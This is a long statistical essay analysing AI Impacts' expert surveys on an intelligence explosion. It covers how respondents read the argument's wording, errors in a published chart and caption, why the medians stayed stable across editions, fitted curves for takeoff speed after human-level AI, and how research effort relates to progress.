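The conclusion is only that the loop *could* make progress more than ten times faster, so researchers with the same opinion may answer differently depending on how they read "could". A researcher might think there would be a 30 percent chance of such a speed-up if AI did nearly all research and development. If she takes "could" literally, she should choose "quite likely", because something with a 30 percent chance could happen. If she reads it as "would", she should choose "unlikely", the band for 21 to 40 percent, which is three bands lower.

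The argument is very easy to accept if "could" is read literally, yet 23 percent of respondents gave it a chance of 20 percent or less. Either they thought a tenfold speed-up was close to impossible even with machines doing almost all the research, or they read "could" as closer to "probably would". The second explanation is probably true of many of them, but nobody has checked.

"Broadly correct" is just as open to interpretation. If the speed of progress rose by 26 percent a year, it would take ten years to increase tenfold, not the five that the argument allows. Researchers who expect this might call the argument broadly correct because the feedback loop does speed up progress, or wrong because the speed-up takes twice as long.

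Someone could also expect the speed-up but reject the reasoning. They might think that a billion copies of a machine as good as today's best scientists would make technology advance ten times faster, even if AI itself stopped improving. The feedback loop would then contribute little to the speed-up.

Each respondent has to combine all these judgments into one answer. Someone who is 90 percent sure of the mechanism, and gives the conclusion a 50 percent chance if the mechanism is right, should give the whole argument a 45 percent chance of being right. Someone who is only 50 percent sure of the mechanism, but thinks the conclusion would almost certainly follow from it, should give about the same figure. Both would choose "about even chance", even though they disagree about where the argument is weak.

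AI Impacts handled another argument in the same survey differently. Respondents read a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the danger of machines that pursue badly specified goals, then answered separate questions about how important the problem is, how valuable it is to work on today and how hard it is. Asking separately about the mechanism and the conclusion of the explosion argument would show which step researchers doubt.

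It would also help to know how much the wording affects the answers. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people explain aloud what they think each one means as they take the survey, which should catch the worst misunderstandings. For several topics, it also asks similar questions in different ways. But everyone who judged the explosion argument read the same text, so nobody knows how many would have answered differently if it had said "would" instead of "could".

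A question's phrasing might have a large effect on the answers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of the size of existential risks from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers phrased the question. Grace and colleagues think AI experts may be less easily swayed.

### The 2023 answers

In 2023, the question about the intelligence explosion argument received 299 answers, which AI Impacts published by band. The last column of this table gives a running total of the answers, starting with the most sceptical band.

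| Answer | Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 23% | 23% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% | 47% |
| About even chance | 41–60% | 24% | 71% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 20% | 91% |
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 9% | 100% |

The first four answers were almost equally popular. For every two people who found the argument quite likely to be correct, about five found it quite unlikely.

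The median is the 150th of the 299 answers. About 141 people chose the two lowest bands, so the median is roughly the ninth-lowest of the 72 or so answers in the middle band. If the estimates in that band are spread evenly from 40 to 60 percent, the median is about 42 or 43 percent.

This figure is rough, because many people who choose the middle band may mean exactly 50 percent. If all of them did, the median would be 50. But the median answer would have changed from "about even" to "unlikely" if only about nine people in the middle band had chosen "unlikely" instead.

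Chance alone could produce a difference of that size. With a margin of error of about six points, the true share of researchers like these who would answer below "about even" could be anywhere from 41 to 53 percent, so the survey can't show whether the typical researcher would answer "about even" or "unlikely".

About three quarters of respondents chose a band other than the median one. If the estimates are spread evenly within each band, the interquartile range runs from about 22 to about 64 percent. That range includes both respondents who think the argument is probably wrong and respondents who think it is probably right.

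Depending on how one groups the bands, the same answers can sound like support or like rejection:

- 53 percent of researchers gave the argument an about even chance or better.
- 47 percent gave it less than an about even chance.
- 71 percent gave it an about even chance or worse.
- 29 percent thought it likely or quite likely to be correct.

All four statements are true. The first and third both describe a majority because each counts the 24 percent in the middle. AI Impacts used the first grouping when it summarised the 2022 survey, in which 54 percent gave the argument about an even chance or better.

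The blog Slate Star Codex instead split the middle band of the 2016 answers in two and estimated that about 40 percent of researchers thought the argument more likely right than wrong. The same method gives 41 percent for 2023. It also assumes that answers are spread evenly within the band, but it is fairer than counting all the undecided researchers on one side.

### Two errors in the published figure

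The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* has the wrong labels on its bar chart of these results. One end of the scale is labeled "Quite likely (0-20%)" and the other "Quite unlikely (81-100%)", and the percentages for "likely" and "unlikely" are also swapped. In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts paired 0–20% with "quite unlikely" and 81–100% with "quite likely", and its page on the 2023 results has the same pairs. The mistake is therefore in the chart, not in the options that respondents chose from.

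Readers will reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they trust the chart's words or its percentages. With the correct pairs, 29 percent of respondents in 2023 gave the argument a chance above 60 percent. With the percentages reversed, that share would be 47 percent, and the estimated median would be 57 or 58 percent instead of 42 or 43. Both estimated medians fall in the middle band of 41 to 60 percent, so comparing the chart with the median reported in the text would not reveal the mistake.

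The percentages matter because "quite likely" means "very likely" to some English speakers and only "fairly likely" to others. AI Impacts called the top band "very likely" in its summary of the 2022 results.

The second error is in the caption, in both the journal version and the 2024 preprint. Grace and colleagues write that most respondents see a roughly even chance or better that progress would become more than ten times faster "within 5 years of HLMI being achieved", but the argument respondents judged does not mention HLMI.

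The slip is understandable, because the 2022 questionnaire defined HLMI at the top of the same group of questions, and some respondents may well have had it in mind. But the five years in the argument are the period in which the feedback loop speeds up progress, and the loop starts when AI systems do nearly all research and development. That could happen before HLMI or long after it.

Suppose AI takes over nearly all research in 2040 and technology is advancing twelve times faster by 2044, but no machine can wire a house until 2052. The argument would then have proved right eight years before HLMI.

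If HLMI arrives in 2040 but governments and laboratories keep most research in human hands until 2050, the caption's five years would still end in 2045, because HLMI depends only on what machines could do. There might not be much acceleration by then, but the argument would remain untested, because its premise is about what AI systems actually do.

The caption also changes "could cause" to "becomes", which makes a judgment about an argument look like a forecast. No one asked respondents for the chance of a speed-up within five years of HLMI, so combining the three questions does not justify placing 42 percent as a five-year figure between the speed-up question's medians of 20 percent for two years after HLMI and 80 percent for thirty.

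### How the authors have summarised the answers

In 2017, Grace and colleagues called explosive progress "possible but improbable." They based this on researchers' median estimates of a 10 percent chance of vastly superhuman machines and a 20 percent chance of a technological speed-up within two years of machines reaching human level, and did not cite the answers to the argument question. They used "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI would quickly become vastly better than humans at all tasks, whereas the argument question is about the speed of technological progress.

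The summary of the 2022 survey was very different. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Katja Grace reported the "about even chance" for the argument and the much higher thirty-year medians for vastly superhuman machines and a speed-up. The two-year medians had not changed, but AI Impacts gave them only below the summary on its results page.

Most of the difference between the 2017 and 2022 summaries comes from which results they report. The 2017 summary uses the two-year answers, which suggest that researchers consider an explosion improbable, while the 2022 summary uses the thirty-year answers, which suggest that they consider it rather likely.

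In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues concluded from all three questions that the typical respondent was on the whole not expecting an intelligence explosion to bring "a rapid acceleration of progress", but gave the possibility "substantial credence". This reasonably describes the answers to the argument question, where the median is probably a little below even. It also fits the two-year answers, though 10 percent is rather low to call substantial.

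In the 2025 journal version, Grace and colleagues drop the word "rapid" and write that the median participant did not overall expect "an intelligence explosion". This wording is harder to reconcile with the thirty-year answers, in which the median researcher gave a dramatic speed-up an 80 percent chance.

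## How the answers changed between 2016 and 2023

Four of the five medians for the time after HLMI were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The fifth, the chance of vastly superhuman machines within thirty years, rose from 50 to 60 percent between 2016 and 2022. But from 2016 to 2023, researchers moved their expected date for HLMI itself fourteen years earlier, and thirteen years of that shift came after the 2022 edition.

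### The answers in three editions

The table shows the median answers that Grace and colleagues published for each edition, with the number of people who answered in brackets.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vastly superhuman machines within 2 years of HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| Vastly superhuman machines within 30 years of HLMI | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |
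| Dramatic technological speed-up within 2 years of HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Dramatic technological speed-up within 30 years of HLMI | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| Explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |

The last row is the least informative because its median can only be one of five wide bands, and in both 2016 and 2023 the median came close to falling in the "unlikely" band.

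AI Impacts also published the share of respondents in each band, which allows a finer comparison.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
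| **Estimated average** | 43.4% | 44.8% | 43.6% |
| **Standard error, in points** | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The averages in the table are calculated as if everyone in a band had answered with its midpoint: 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent. For 2016, the calculation is 0.25 × 10 + 0.24 × 30 + 0.22 × 50 + 0.17 × 70 + 0.12 × 90 = 43.4. The standard error is roughly how far an average like this typically differs from the true one because of chance in who received the question.

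From 2022 to 2023 the average fell by 1.2 points. Allowing for chance in both samples, the true change was probably between a fall of 5 points and a rise of 2.6. It is striking that confidence in the argument grew so little, if at all, during fourteen months that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Some evidence suggests that the spread of opinion changed, although the average didn't. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents in the two extreme bands fell from 37 to 27 percent, while the share who answered "likely" rose from 17 to 26 percent. Two random samples from the same population would differ this much only about one time in forty. But one such result among three pairs of editions is weak evidence, and by 2023 the share in the extreme bands had risen again to 32 percent.

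### The expected date of HLMI

To find the expected date of HLMI, Grace and colleagues fit a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and read off the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. (AI Impacts first reported 2059 for 2022, and the figure moved by a year after small changes to the code and the data cleaning.)

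Survey respondents forecast in 2016 that HLMI was 45 years away. The forecast fell to 38 years in 2022 and 24 years in 2023. Six of the seven years' drop between 2016 and 2022 came from the passage of time, since the predicted date moved only from 2061 to 2060.

The drop in 2023 is too large to be chance. After Grace and colleagues excluded the most extreme answers, the wait for an even chance of HLMI was about 12 years shorter than in 2022 among people who named a year for a given probability (confidence interval about 8 to 17 years). By the same method, the wait until machines could do an AI researcher's job shortened by about 22 years (interval 9 to 35). The second change matters more for what happens after HLMI, since the feedback loop in an intelligence explosion depends on machines doing AI research.

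Researchers gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2025 in the 2016 survey, by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey. Researchers in 2023 were more confident than those in 2016 that HLMI would arrive by the middle of the century, but not that it would arrive within a few years.

### What an earlier date and an unchanged aftermath imply

If HLMI comes sooner and the time from HLMI to vastly superhuman machines stays the same, those machines come sooner too. In 2022 the group's answers put the chance of HLMI by 2060 at 50 percent, and the chance of vastly superhuman machines within thirty years of HLMI at 60 percent. If that 60 percent holds whenever HLMI arrives, these answers imply at least a 30 percent chance (half of 60 percent) of vastly superhuman machines by 2090. The same calculation with the 2023 answers gives at least 30 percent by 2077.

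The forecast for a dramatic speed-up also moved thirteen years earlier. The estimated chance of one was at least 40 percent by 2090 in the 2022 answers and by 2077 in the 2023 answers.

The thirteen-year change shortens only the time before HLMI. A government that wanted safety rules in place before human-level machines arrived had 38 years on the 2022 forecast and 24 on the 2023 forecast. The researchers did not change how fast they expected events to unfold after HLMI, so a government that planned to wait for HLMI and then respond had no reason to change its plans.

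Researchers can reasonably change their minds about when HLMI will arrive without changing their minds about what will happen afterward. A chatbot that writes working code is good evidence that HLMI is closer than it seemed, but much weaker evidence about how quickly robots will get cheaper once machines can design them, or how long a drug trial will take.

But some of the news in 2023 should have affected both. Anyone who came to expect machines to automate AI research decades sooner than they had thought might also have expected that research to speed up before HLMI and stay fast afterwards. However, if the speedup happens before HLMI, less of it remains for the two years after. These effects push the answers in opposite directions and could have cancelled out.

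In 2023, AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and 1,714 people answered the one about when HLMI will arrive, so most people who answered a question about what happens after HLMI should also have given a date for it. The public data could therefore show whether people who expect HLMI early also expect rapid change after it. If they do, it is odd that the dates generally moved earlier while the answers about what happens afterwards stayed the same.

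### Why the answers might be so stable

Researchers may really have held the same opinion for seven years, but the way AI Impacts asks the questions and summarises the answers could also make opinion look more stable than it is. Outsiders can check some of these possibilities because Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers from 2022 and 2023. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data with new open-source software. Weinstein-Raun (2024), in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, invited anyone to use the code for their own analyses.

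If researchers had settled views about what happens after machines reach human level, the medians would stay the same. But newcomers would have to pick up those views from the field, because the respondents were mostly different people. The team invited 1,634 authors in 2016. In 2022 it used half of its author list, about 4,271 people, so the whole list would have been around 8,500, and at most about a fifth of them can have received the 2016 invitation.

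Individual researchers can also change their forecasts while the combined forecast stays stable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of people who had taken the 2016 survey. Their combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the main surveys of 2016 and 2022 produced almost identical dates. Some of that shift may come from the wording, since AI Impacts notes that the 2019 survey defined HLMI differently.

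The best way to test whether opinions are settled is to ask the same people the same question twice. AI Impacts did this in 2022 with returning participants, in what it called a "matched panel". Comparing each person's two answers would show whether individuals had kept their views on the aftermath or changed them in ways that cancelled out. To make this comparison, an outsider would need files that link each person's answers across editions, not just the anonymised answers from one edition.

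People tend to answer in round numbers such as 10, 20 or 50 percent, so the median can stay the same even when opinion changes. Suppose 15 percent of respondents answer exactly 20 percent. The median will be 20 percent whenever between 35 and 50 percent of respondents give a higher answer, so that share could shift by almost fifteen points without changing the median.

Rounding can also turn a tiny change in the answers into a large change in the median. Suppose nobody answers between 51 and 59. If 51 percent of respondents say 50 or less in one edition and 49 percent do in the next, the median rises from 50 to 60. This could explain the only median that changed in seven years, the one for vastly superhuman machines within thirty years. With 214 answers in 2016 and 371 in 2022, chance alone could shift the share who say 50 or less by about eight points.

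Rounding is the easiest explanation to check, because anyone with the raw answers can count how many people wrote exactly 20 and compare the averages and quartiles for 2022 and 2023. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The average for the argument question also hardly moved, and respondents to that question chose a band instead of writing a number.

Few respondents had thought hard about these questions before, and they had about fifteen minutes for the whole survey. They may have taken a cue from the wording, giving a low probability for two years because it sounds short and a high one for thirty years because it sounds long. If so, the same wording would produce the same numbers in every edition, whatever was happening in AI. The two-year median of 10 percent in Müller and Bostrom's poll also fits this explanation.

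The shift in the predicted date of HLMI shows that hurried answers can change. But by 2023 even hurried respondents had read a great deal about chatbots, which could help them estimate when machines would match people, though not what would happen in the two years after that.

One could look for this effect by comparing people who had thought about the subject with people who had not. Prior thought does seem to matter elsewhere in the survey. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 9 percent among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5 percent among those who had thought little. But the comparison would be imprecise for the questions about the aftermath, because only about 300 people answered each one. If 7.6 percent of them had given the timing of HLMI a great deal of thought, that group would contain only about 23 people.

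AI Impacts could learn more by asking some respondents about five and sixty years instead of two and thirty. If they still answered 20 and 80 percent, the form of the question would clearly be producing those numbers. The existing data cannot show this, because every edition used the same two periods.

The small number of respondents, only a few hundred per question, is a poor explanation for the unchanged medians, because small samples usually make results vary more. A modest change could still have gone undetected, perhaps four or five points in the average for the argument question.

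Samples of this size would not hide a big change in opinion. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 to 69 percent. Only 167 people answered that question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, fewer than answered any of the 2022 questions about what happens after machines reach human level. The rise also shows that AI researchers did change their minds about related matters during those six years.

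AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, and added four more venues in 2023. If authors from the new venues were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion, their answers could have masked growing belief in one among NeurIPS and ICML authors. The wider pool cannot explain why the answers were so similar in 2016 and 2022.

This explanation is also unlikely for 2023. According to the journal version of the paper, 58 percent of that year's participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. If their average for the argument question had risen from 44.8 to 50 percent, everyone else would have had to average about 35 percent to bring the overall average down to 43.6. A fifteen-point gap between the two groups would be hard to describe as "very similar".

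In the preprint, Grace and colleagues said only that the two groups were similar "where we checked", which may not have included the questions about what happens after machines reach human level. If the public file records where each person had published, a separate average for NeurIPS and ICML authors would show whether the two groups also answered those questions similarly.

In 2023 the pool changed, and the team also began paying participants and altered the order of the questions. Any of these changes could have shifted the answers a little, but they are unlikely to have cancelled out a real change in opinion on all three questions.

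The most likely explanation is a mixture. Rounding probably makes the medians look steadier than opinion really is, and many respondents seem to have answered from a general sense of how long two or thirty years is. If so, the stability of the answers is little reason to trust them, because a first impression does not become more reliable when new respondents share it. Considered forecasts that stayed the same through seven years of surprises would deserve some extra weight.

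### The 2024 edition

AI Impacts ran a fourth edition of the survey in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. In July 2025, Grace wrote that they "should be out soon", in reply to a forum post asking for newer surveys of AI researchers (AlexChalk 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). The journal paper published that October covered only the 2022 and 2023 surveys. At the end of that month, Grace wrote in an FAQ on the AI Impacts blog that the 2024 results were "coming soon", and the FAQ was still the blog's newest post in January 2026.

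Researchers' forecasts of when machines will reach human level hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, but they did change in the fourteen months before October 2023. In the existing surveys, only that period can show whether expectations about what happens afterward change along with the expected date. The 2024 answers would be useful because they could provide a second test.

The newest published answers are more than three years old, and researchers' attitudes may have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 ESPAI, about 35 percent had said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions are too different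 for the two figures to measure a trend. A researcher might also want to slow down because she expects an intelligence explosion or because of some other worry.

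## What the answers imply about the speed of the transition

No survey question covered how long the transition after HLMI would take, but the answers imply rough figures. Treated as one person's forecast, the 2023 medians give a 50% chance of a tenfold speed-up in technological progress within about nine years of HLMI, and of vastly superhuman machines within about twenty-one. By those figures, the takeoff would last longer than a few years but less than a human lifetime. Both figures depend heavily on how one interpolates between two and thirty years after HLMI, because no question covered the years in between.

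### From two percentages to a delay

A full forecast is a curve *F*(*t*), the chance that the event has happened within *t* years of HLMI. A common choice for waiting times, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, is

*F*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−(*t*/*θ*)^*k*)

Here *θ* sets the time scale and *k* sets the shape. If *k* is 1, an event that has not happened yet has the same chance of happening every year. If *k* is below 1, that chance falls over time. The curve has two unknowns, so the medians for two and thirty years are just enough to determine it.

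For the speed-up question the points are 20 percent at two years and 80 percent at thirty:

1. Rearranging the formula gives (*t*/*θ*)^*k* = −ln(1 − *F*), which is 0.223 at two years and 1.609 at thirty.
2. Dividing the second value by the first removes *θ* and leaves 15^*k* = 7.21, so *k* is about 0.73.
3. Putting *k* back into the thirty-year equation gives a *θ* of about 15.6 years.
4. Setting *F* to one half gives *t* = 15.6 × 0.693^(1/0.73), or about nine and a half years.

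The same steps for the superhuman question, using 10 and 60 percent, give a *k* of 0.80, a *θ* of 33.5 years and a 50 percent chance after about 21 years. The first and last rows of this table are the survey medians, and the other rows are calculated from the curves.

| Years after HLMI | Dramatic technological speed-up | Vastly superhuman machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 35% | 20% |
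| 10 | 51% | 32% |
| 20 | 70% | 48% |
| 30 | 80% | 60% |

If HLMI arrived in 2047, the curves would imply a 50% chance of the speed-up by about 2056 and of vastly superhuman machines by about 2068.

Other curves also pass exactly through the same points. The simplest is a straight line, which raises the probability by 2.1 percentage points a year for the speed-up and 1.8 for superhuman machines. In a lognormal curve, the step from two years to four counts the same as the step from fifteen to thirty. A fourth curve has a steady yearly chance but includes a probability that the event never happens, which is 19 percent for the speed-up and 35 percent for superhuman machines.

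| Way of filling in the gap | Even odds of the speed-up | Even odds of superhuman machines |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 16 years | 24 years |
| The curve above | 9.5 years | 21 years |
| Lognormal curve | 8 years | 19 years |
| Steady yearly chance, or never | 7 years | 17 years |

All four curves match the survey answers perfectly, so the answers give no reason to prefer one. The straight line is probably the least natural, because its slope drops from 10 percentage points a year to 2.1 at the end of the second year. On all four curves, the speed-up comes first, by eight to twelve years. Without a curve, the answers show only that the even-odds point for each event lies between two and thirty years.

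Small changes in the medians also shift the implied delays. If the median two-year answer for the speed-up had been 15 or 25 percent instead of 20, the implied delay would be eleven or eight years instead of nine and a half. In 2016 the thirty-year median for superhuman machines was 50 percent, which put even odds at exactly thirty years without the need for a curve. The rise to 60 percent cut the implied delay by about nine years, although rounding alone could have produced that rise.

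### Why the chance is highest at the start

Regardless of the choice of curve, the median answers imply that the yearly chance of each development is roughly twice as high in the first two years as in the following 28. A 20 percent chance of the speed-up over two years is about 10.6 percent a year. Over the next 28 years, the chance that it still hasn't happened falls from 80 to 20 percent, which takes only 4.8 percent a year. For superhuman machines, the yearly chance falls from 5.1 to 2.9 percent.

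If the chance were the same every year, a 20 percent probability within two years would imply 96 percent within thirty years, and 10 percent would imply 79 percent. The median thirty-year answers were lower, at 80 and 60 percent respectively.

A researcher who cannot decide between a fast and a slow takeoff would give answers like these. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a fast takeoff, in which the speed-up has a 40 percent chance of starting in any given year, and an 80 percent chance of a slow one, in which the yearly chance is 4.5 percent. Her overall forecast is then a 20 percent chance that the speed-up starts within two years and an 80 percent chance that it starts within thirty, the same as the survey medians.

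Her yearly chance of a speed-up starts at nearly 12 percent and falls because each year without one makes her less confident that Ana is right. After two such years, her confidence in Ana has dropped from 20 to 9 percent, and the yearly chance to under 8. After ten, she has almost ruled Ana out. For someone with this forecast, the first few years after HLMI would be by far the most informative, and a government could reasonably relax some of its emergency measures if nothing dramatic happened during that time.

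Disagreement between respondents who are sure of a fast takeoff and those who are sure of a slow one could explain this pattern in the average answers, but not in the medians. Suppose every respondent believed in a steady yearly chance of the speed-up, high for some and low for others. They would rank in the same order at both horizons, so the respondent with the median answer at two years would also have the median answer at thirty. A median of 20 percent at two years would then imply a median of 96 percent at thirty. The actual median at thirty years was 80 percent, so at least some respondents must expect the yearly chance to fall, or must think the speed-up may never come.

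*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which collects experts' predictions on many AI questions, found that roughly half of the total variation in those predictions comes from disagreement between experts and roughly half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Respondents may also have produced the falling yearly chance unintentionally, if they went by how long two and thirty years sound. Two years is one fifteenth of thirty, but few people would give a two-year probability anywhere near as small as one fifteenth of their thirty-year probability.

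### A forecast that may belong to nobody

The curves combine two medians as if one person had given both. Here are three invented researchers whose answers, taken together, have the same medians as the 2023 results for the speed-up question, with the delay the first formula implies for each researcher.

| Researcher | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 80% | 15 years |
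| Second | 20% | 95% | 6.5 years |
| Third | 50% | 60% | 2 years |
| **Median** | **20%** | **80%** | **6.5 years** |

None of the three researchers answered 20 and 80. The curve through the medians gives a delay of nine and a half years, but the median of their individual delays is six and a half. The third researcher expects the speed-up either almost at once or perhaps not at all, and the summary doesn't show this view.

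Real respondents were at least as divided. The quartiles that Grace and colleagues reported for 2016 suggest that about a quarter saw even odds or better of a speed-up within two years, which makes them believers in a fast takeoff by any definition. An implied delay of nine years falls between the views of this group and those of the most sceptical quarter, and few people in either group may have expected it.

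A better estimate would fit a curve to each person's pair of answers and then take the median delay. The published 2023 data should make that possible for nearly 300 people on each question. But Adamczewski points out that analysts must make choices both when they fit a distribution to each response and when they combine the distributions. They have three points per person for HLMI but would have only two here. Anyone who answered 0 or 100 percent would also need special treatment, because the curve never reaches either value.

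Adding nine years to the HLMI date of 2047 also mixes two methods, because that date comes from averaging everyone's curves, while the answers about the aftermath are medians. In 2016 the upper quartile for the chance of a speed-up within two years was 30 points above the median, and the lower quartile was only 15 points below it. Averages would probably give a higher two-year chance than medians do, and so a shorter delay.

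The fixed-year format may shift the answers in the same direction. Grace and colleagues found that it doubled the expected wait for HLMI. If it also doubled the expected delay before the speed-up, correcting for it would reduce that delay from nine and a half years to just under five.

### Whether the three questions agree

The argument question mentions a period of less than five years, so its result can be compared with the speed-up curve at five years, which is 35 percent. The estimated median for the argument was 42 or 43 percent, at the bottom of the "about even chance" band.

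The two numbers measure different things, but the argument should get the higher one. Its conclusion is only about what "could" happen, and the period it covers starts with AI systems already at work, not with machines that someone may still have to build. Some respondents may even have pictured HLMI that had not yet automated AI research, since people asked about occupations gave a later date for automating AI researchers than others gave for HLMI.

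So the comparison shows no contradiction, but it is a weak test. The other ways of estimating the five-year figure give between 26 and 41 percent, and a median of 70 percent for the argument would also have been compatible with all of them. A median of 10 percent would have been harder to explain, because researchers would then have been expecting a rapid speed-up while rejecting the best-known reason for one.

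The order of the two events is more puzzling. If each happened at its even-odds point, technology would advance at ten times its old speed for almost twelve years, making about 117 years' worth of progress at the old rate, before machines became vastly better than people at all professions. Until then, machines that had already overtaken people at every task would still not be vastly better or vastly cheaper in at least one profession.

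In research itself, the order should probably be the reverse. To multiply the speed of progress by ten, machines would have to do far more research than people do now, at a price someone could pay, and that comes close to being "vastly cheaper" than human researchers. The delay must therefore come from other professions. Several readings of the questions make such a delay possible:

- A profession such as hairdressing may have a ceiling, so that a century of progress elsewhere hardly improves it.
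- The factor of ten was only an example. If a respondent counts a tripling as dramatic, twelve years bring about 35 years' worth of progress instead of 117.
- The question asks whether the rate will rise, not whether it will stay high. A burst of discoveries could satisfy it and then fade as the easy ones ran out.
- Progress could be very fast on average but slow in robotics, which would hold back all the manual trades.

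The first and last readings seem the most natural, because both follow from the words "all professions". They explain why the speed-up should come first, but a gap of a decade still looks long. Most respondents probably did not compare the two events. In 2023 they could not have done so within the survey, because AI Impacts asked each participant only one of the three questions.

Someone who did accept all four median answers would give an 80 percent chance to the speed-up within thirty years and a 60 percent chance to vastly superhuman machines. She would therefore have to give at least a 20 percent chance to technology speeding up dramatically without machines becoming vastly better at everything. Her two-year figures would be 20 percent and 10 percent, so there would be at least a 10 percent chance of a speed-up without vastly superhuman machines by then, which is at least half of the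 total chance of a speed-up that early.

Checking whether individual respondents think this way requires data from people who answered more than one question. The correlations that AI Impacts calculated for 2016 can show whether people who expect a speed-up also tend to expect superhuman machines, but not whether their numbers are consistent with each other. The two sets of answers could be perfectly correlated even if everyone put superhuman machines decades after the speed-up, or decades before it. The 2022 data would allow a more direct test: counting how many of the people who answered both questions gave the speed-up a higher probability than superhuman machines.

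### How much research effort a tenfold speed-up would take

If machines can do research, they add researchers, and the speed of the transition depends on how much those extra researchers help. In 2016 AI Impacts asked a related question about past progress in AI. Respondents were asked to imagine that the previous decade had seen less of some input to AI research, and to estimate how much less progress there would have been. Each person received three of the question's five versions.

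| Input | Imagined change | Answers | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | Half as much | 71 | 30% |
| Cost of computing hardware | Falls 5-fold, not 20-fold | 64 | 50% |
| Work on training datasets | Half as much | 71 | 40% |
| Funding | Half as much | 68 | 40% |
| Progress in algorithms | Half as much | 59 | 50% |

The median respondent thought that half the research effort would still have produced 70 percent of the progress. Suppose progress is proportional to effort raised to some power *λ*. Then 0.5^*λ* = 0.7, so *λ* = ln 0.7 / ln 0.5, or about 0.51, which means progress grows roughly with the square root of effort. Ten times the effort would make progress 10^0.51, or about 3.3, times faster. A tenfold speed-up would take 10^(1/0.51), or about 88, times the effort.

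An 88-fold increase takes about six and a half doublings. Research effort would have to double every 3.7 months to reach it within two years of HLMI, or about every 18 months to reach it in nine and a half years, the delay that the fitted curve implies.

According to the survey question, computing had become 20 times cheaper in ten years, so its cost had halved about every 2.3 years. If that trend continued, and computing were the only cost of machine researchers, a fixed budget would buy 88 times as much research effort after about 15 years. Larger budgets or more efficient software would shorten the wait. On these assumptions, a delay of seven to sixteen years looks reasonable, and a speed-up within two years would require research effort to grow much faster than falling computing costs alone would allow.

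But the calculation uses a power law to extend respondents' answer about a world with half as many researchers to a world with 88 times as many. Other rules fit the same answer and give quite different results. Each doubling of effort might add a fixed amount to the speed of progress instead of multiplying it. Or researchers and everything else they need, such as computers, might both be indispensable, in which case a harmonic mean like the one in Jones's model is more suitable.

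| Rule that fits "half the effort, 30% less progress" | Speed with 10 times the effort | Effort needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling multiplies the speed by 1.43 | 3.3 times | 88 times |
| Each doubling adds 30% of the original speed | 2 times | About a billion times |
| Other inputs stay fixed and are indispensable | 1.6 times | Impossible (limit of 1.75 times) |

In the last row, no number of machine researchers would double the speed of progress without more computing power or data. People who disagree about takeoff often disagree about which row is right. Asking about ten or a hundred times as many researchers would have been more useful than asking about halving effort, which cannot show which row is right.

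The other medians suggest that the inputs do depend on one another. If AI progress had followed the logarithm of hardware prices, the smaller fall in prices would have reduced that progress by 46 percent, and the median respondent said 50 percent. That answer attributes nearly all the progress to cheaper hardware. Yet the median respondent also thought that half as much progress in algorithms would have halved progress in AI. Both can be true if new algorithms and better hardware each contributed little without the other. Machine researchers who produced better algorithms but had no more chips would then achieve less than the 88-fold calculation assumes.

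The median is also uncertain. Only 71 people answered the version about effort, and the question gave two sample answers, 50 percent for people who think progress is proportional to the number of researchers and 20 percent for people who think the loss would be smaller. The median of 30 percent falls between them, and the examples may have drawn people towards it. The result is very sensitive to this answer. Under the power law, a tenfold speed-up takes 23 times the effort if the loss is 40 percent, but almost 1,300 times if it is 20 percent.

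When Grace and colleagues repeated the question in 2023, respondents again thought that a slower fall in computing costs would have reduced AI progress the most. Researcher effort was again among the inputs that mattered least, and this time so were algorithms, which had tied for first place in 2016. Grace and colleagues published the 2023 medians only as lines on a chart, so the exponent for that year can't be calculated as precisely. Views on every input varied widely, and there were far more answers of 0 and 100 percent than Grace and colleagues had expected, which made them suspect that some people had misunderstood the question.

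Those extreme answers make no sense as exponents. A loss of 0 percent means extra researchers never help, and a loss of 100 percent means half as many researchers would have achieved nothing. A median is fairly robust to a few such answers at each end, but less so if one end has many more than the other.

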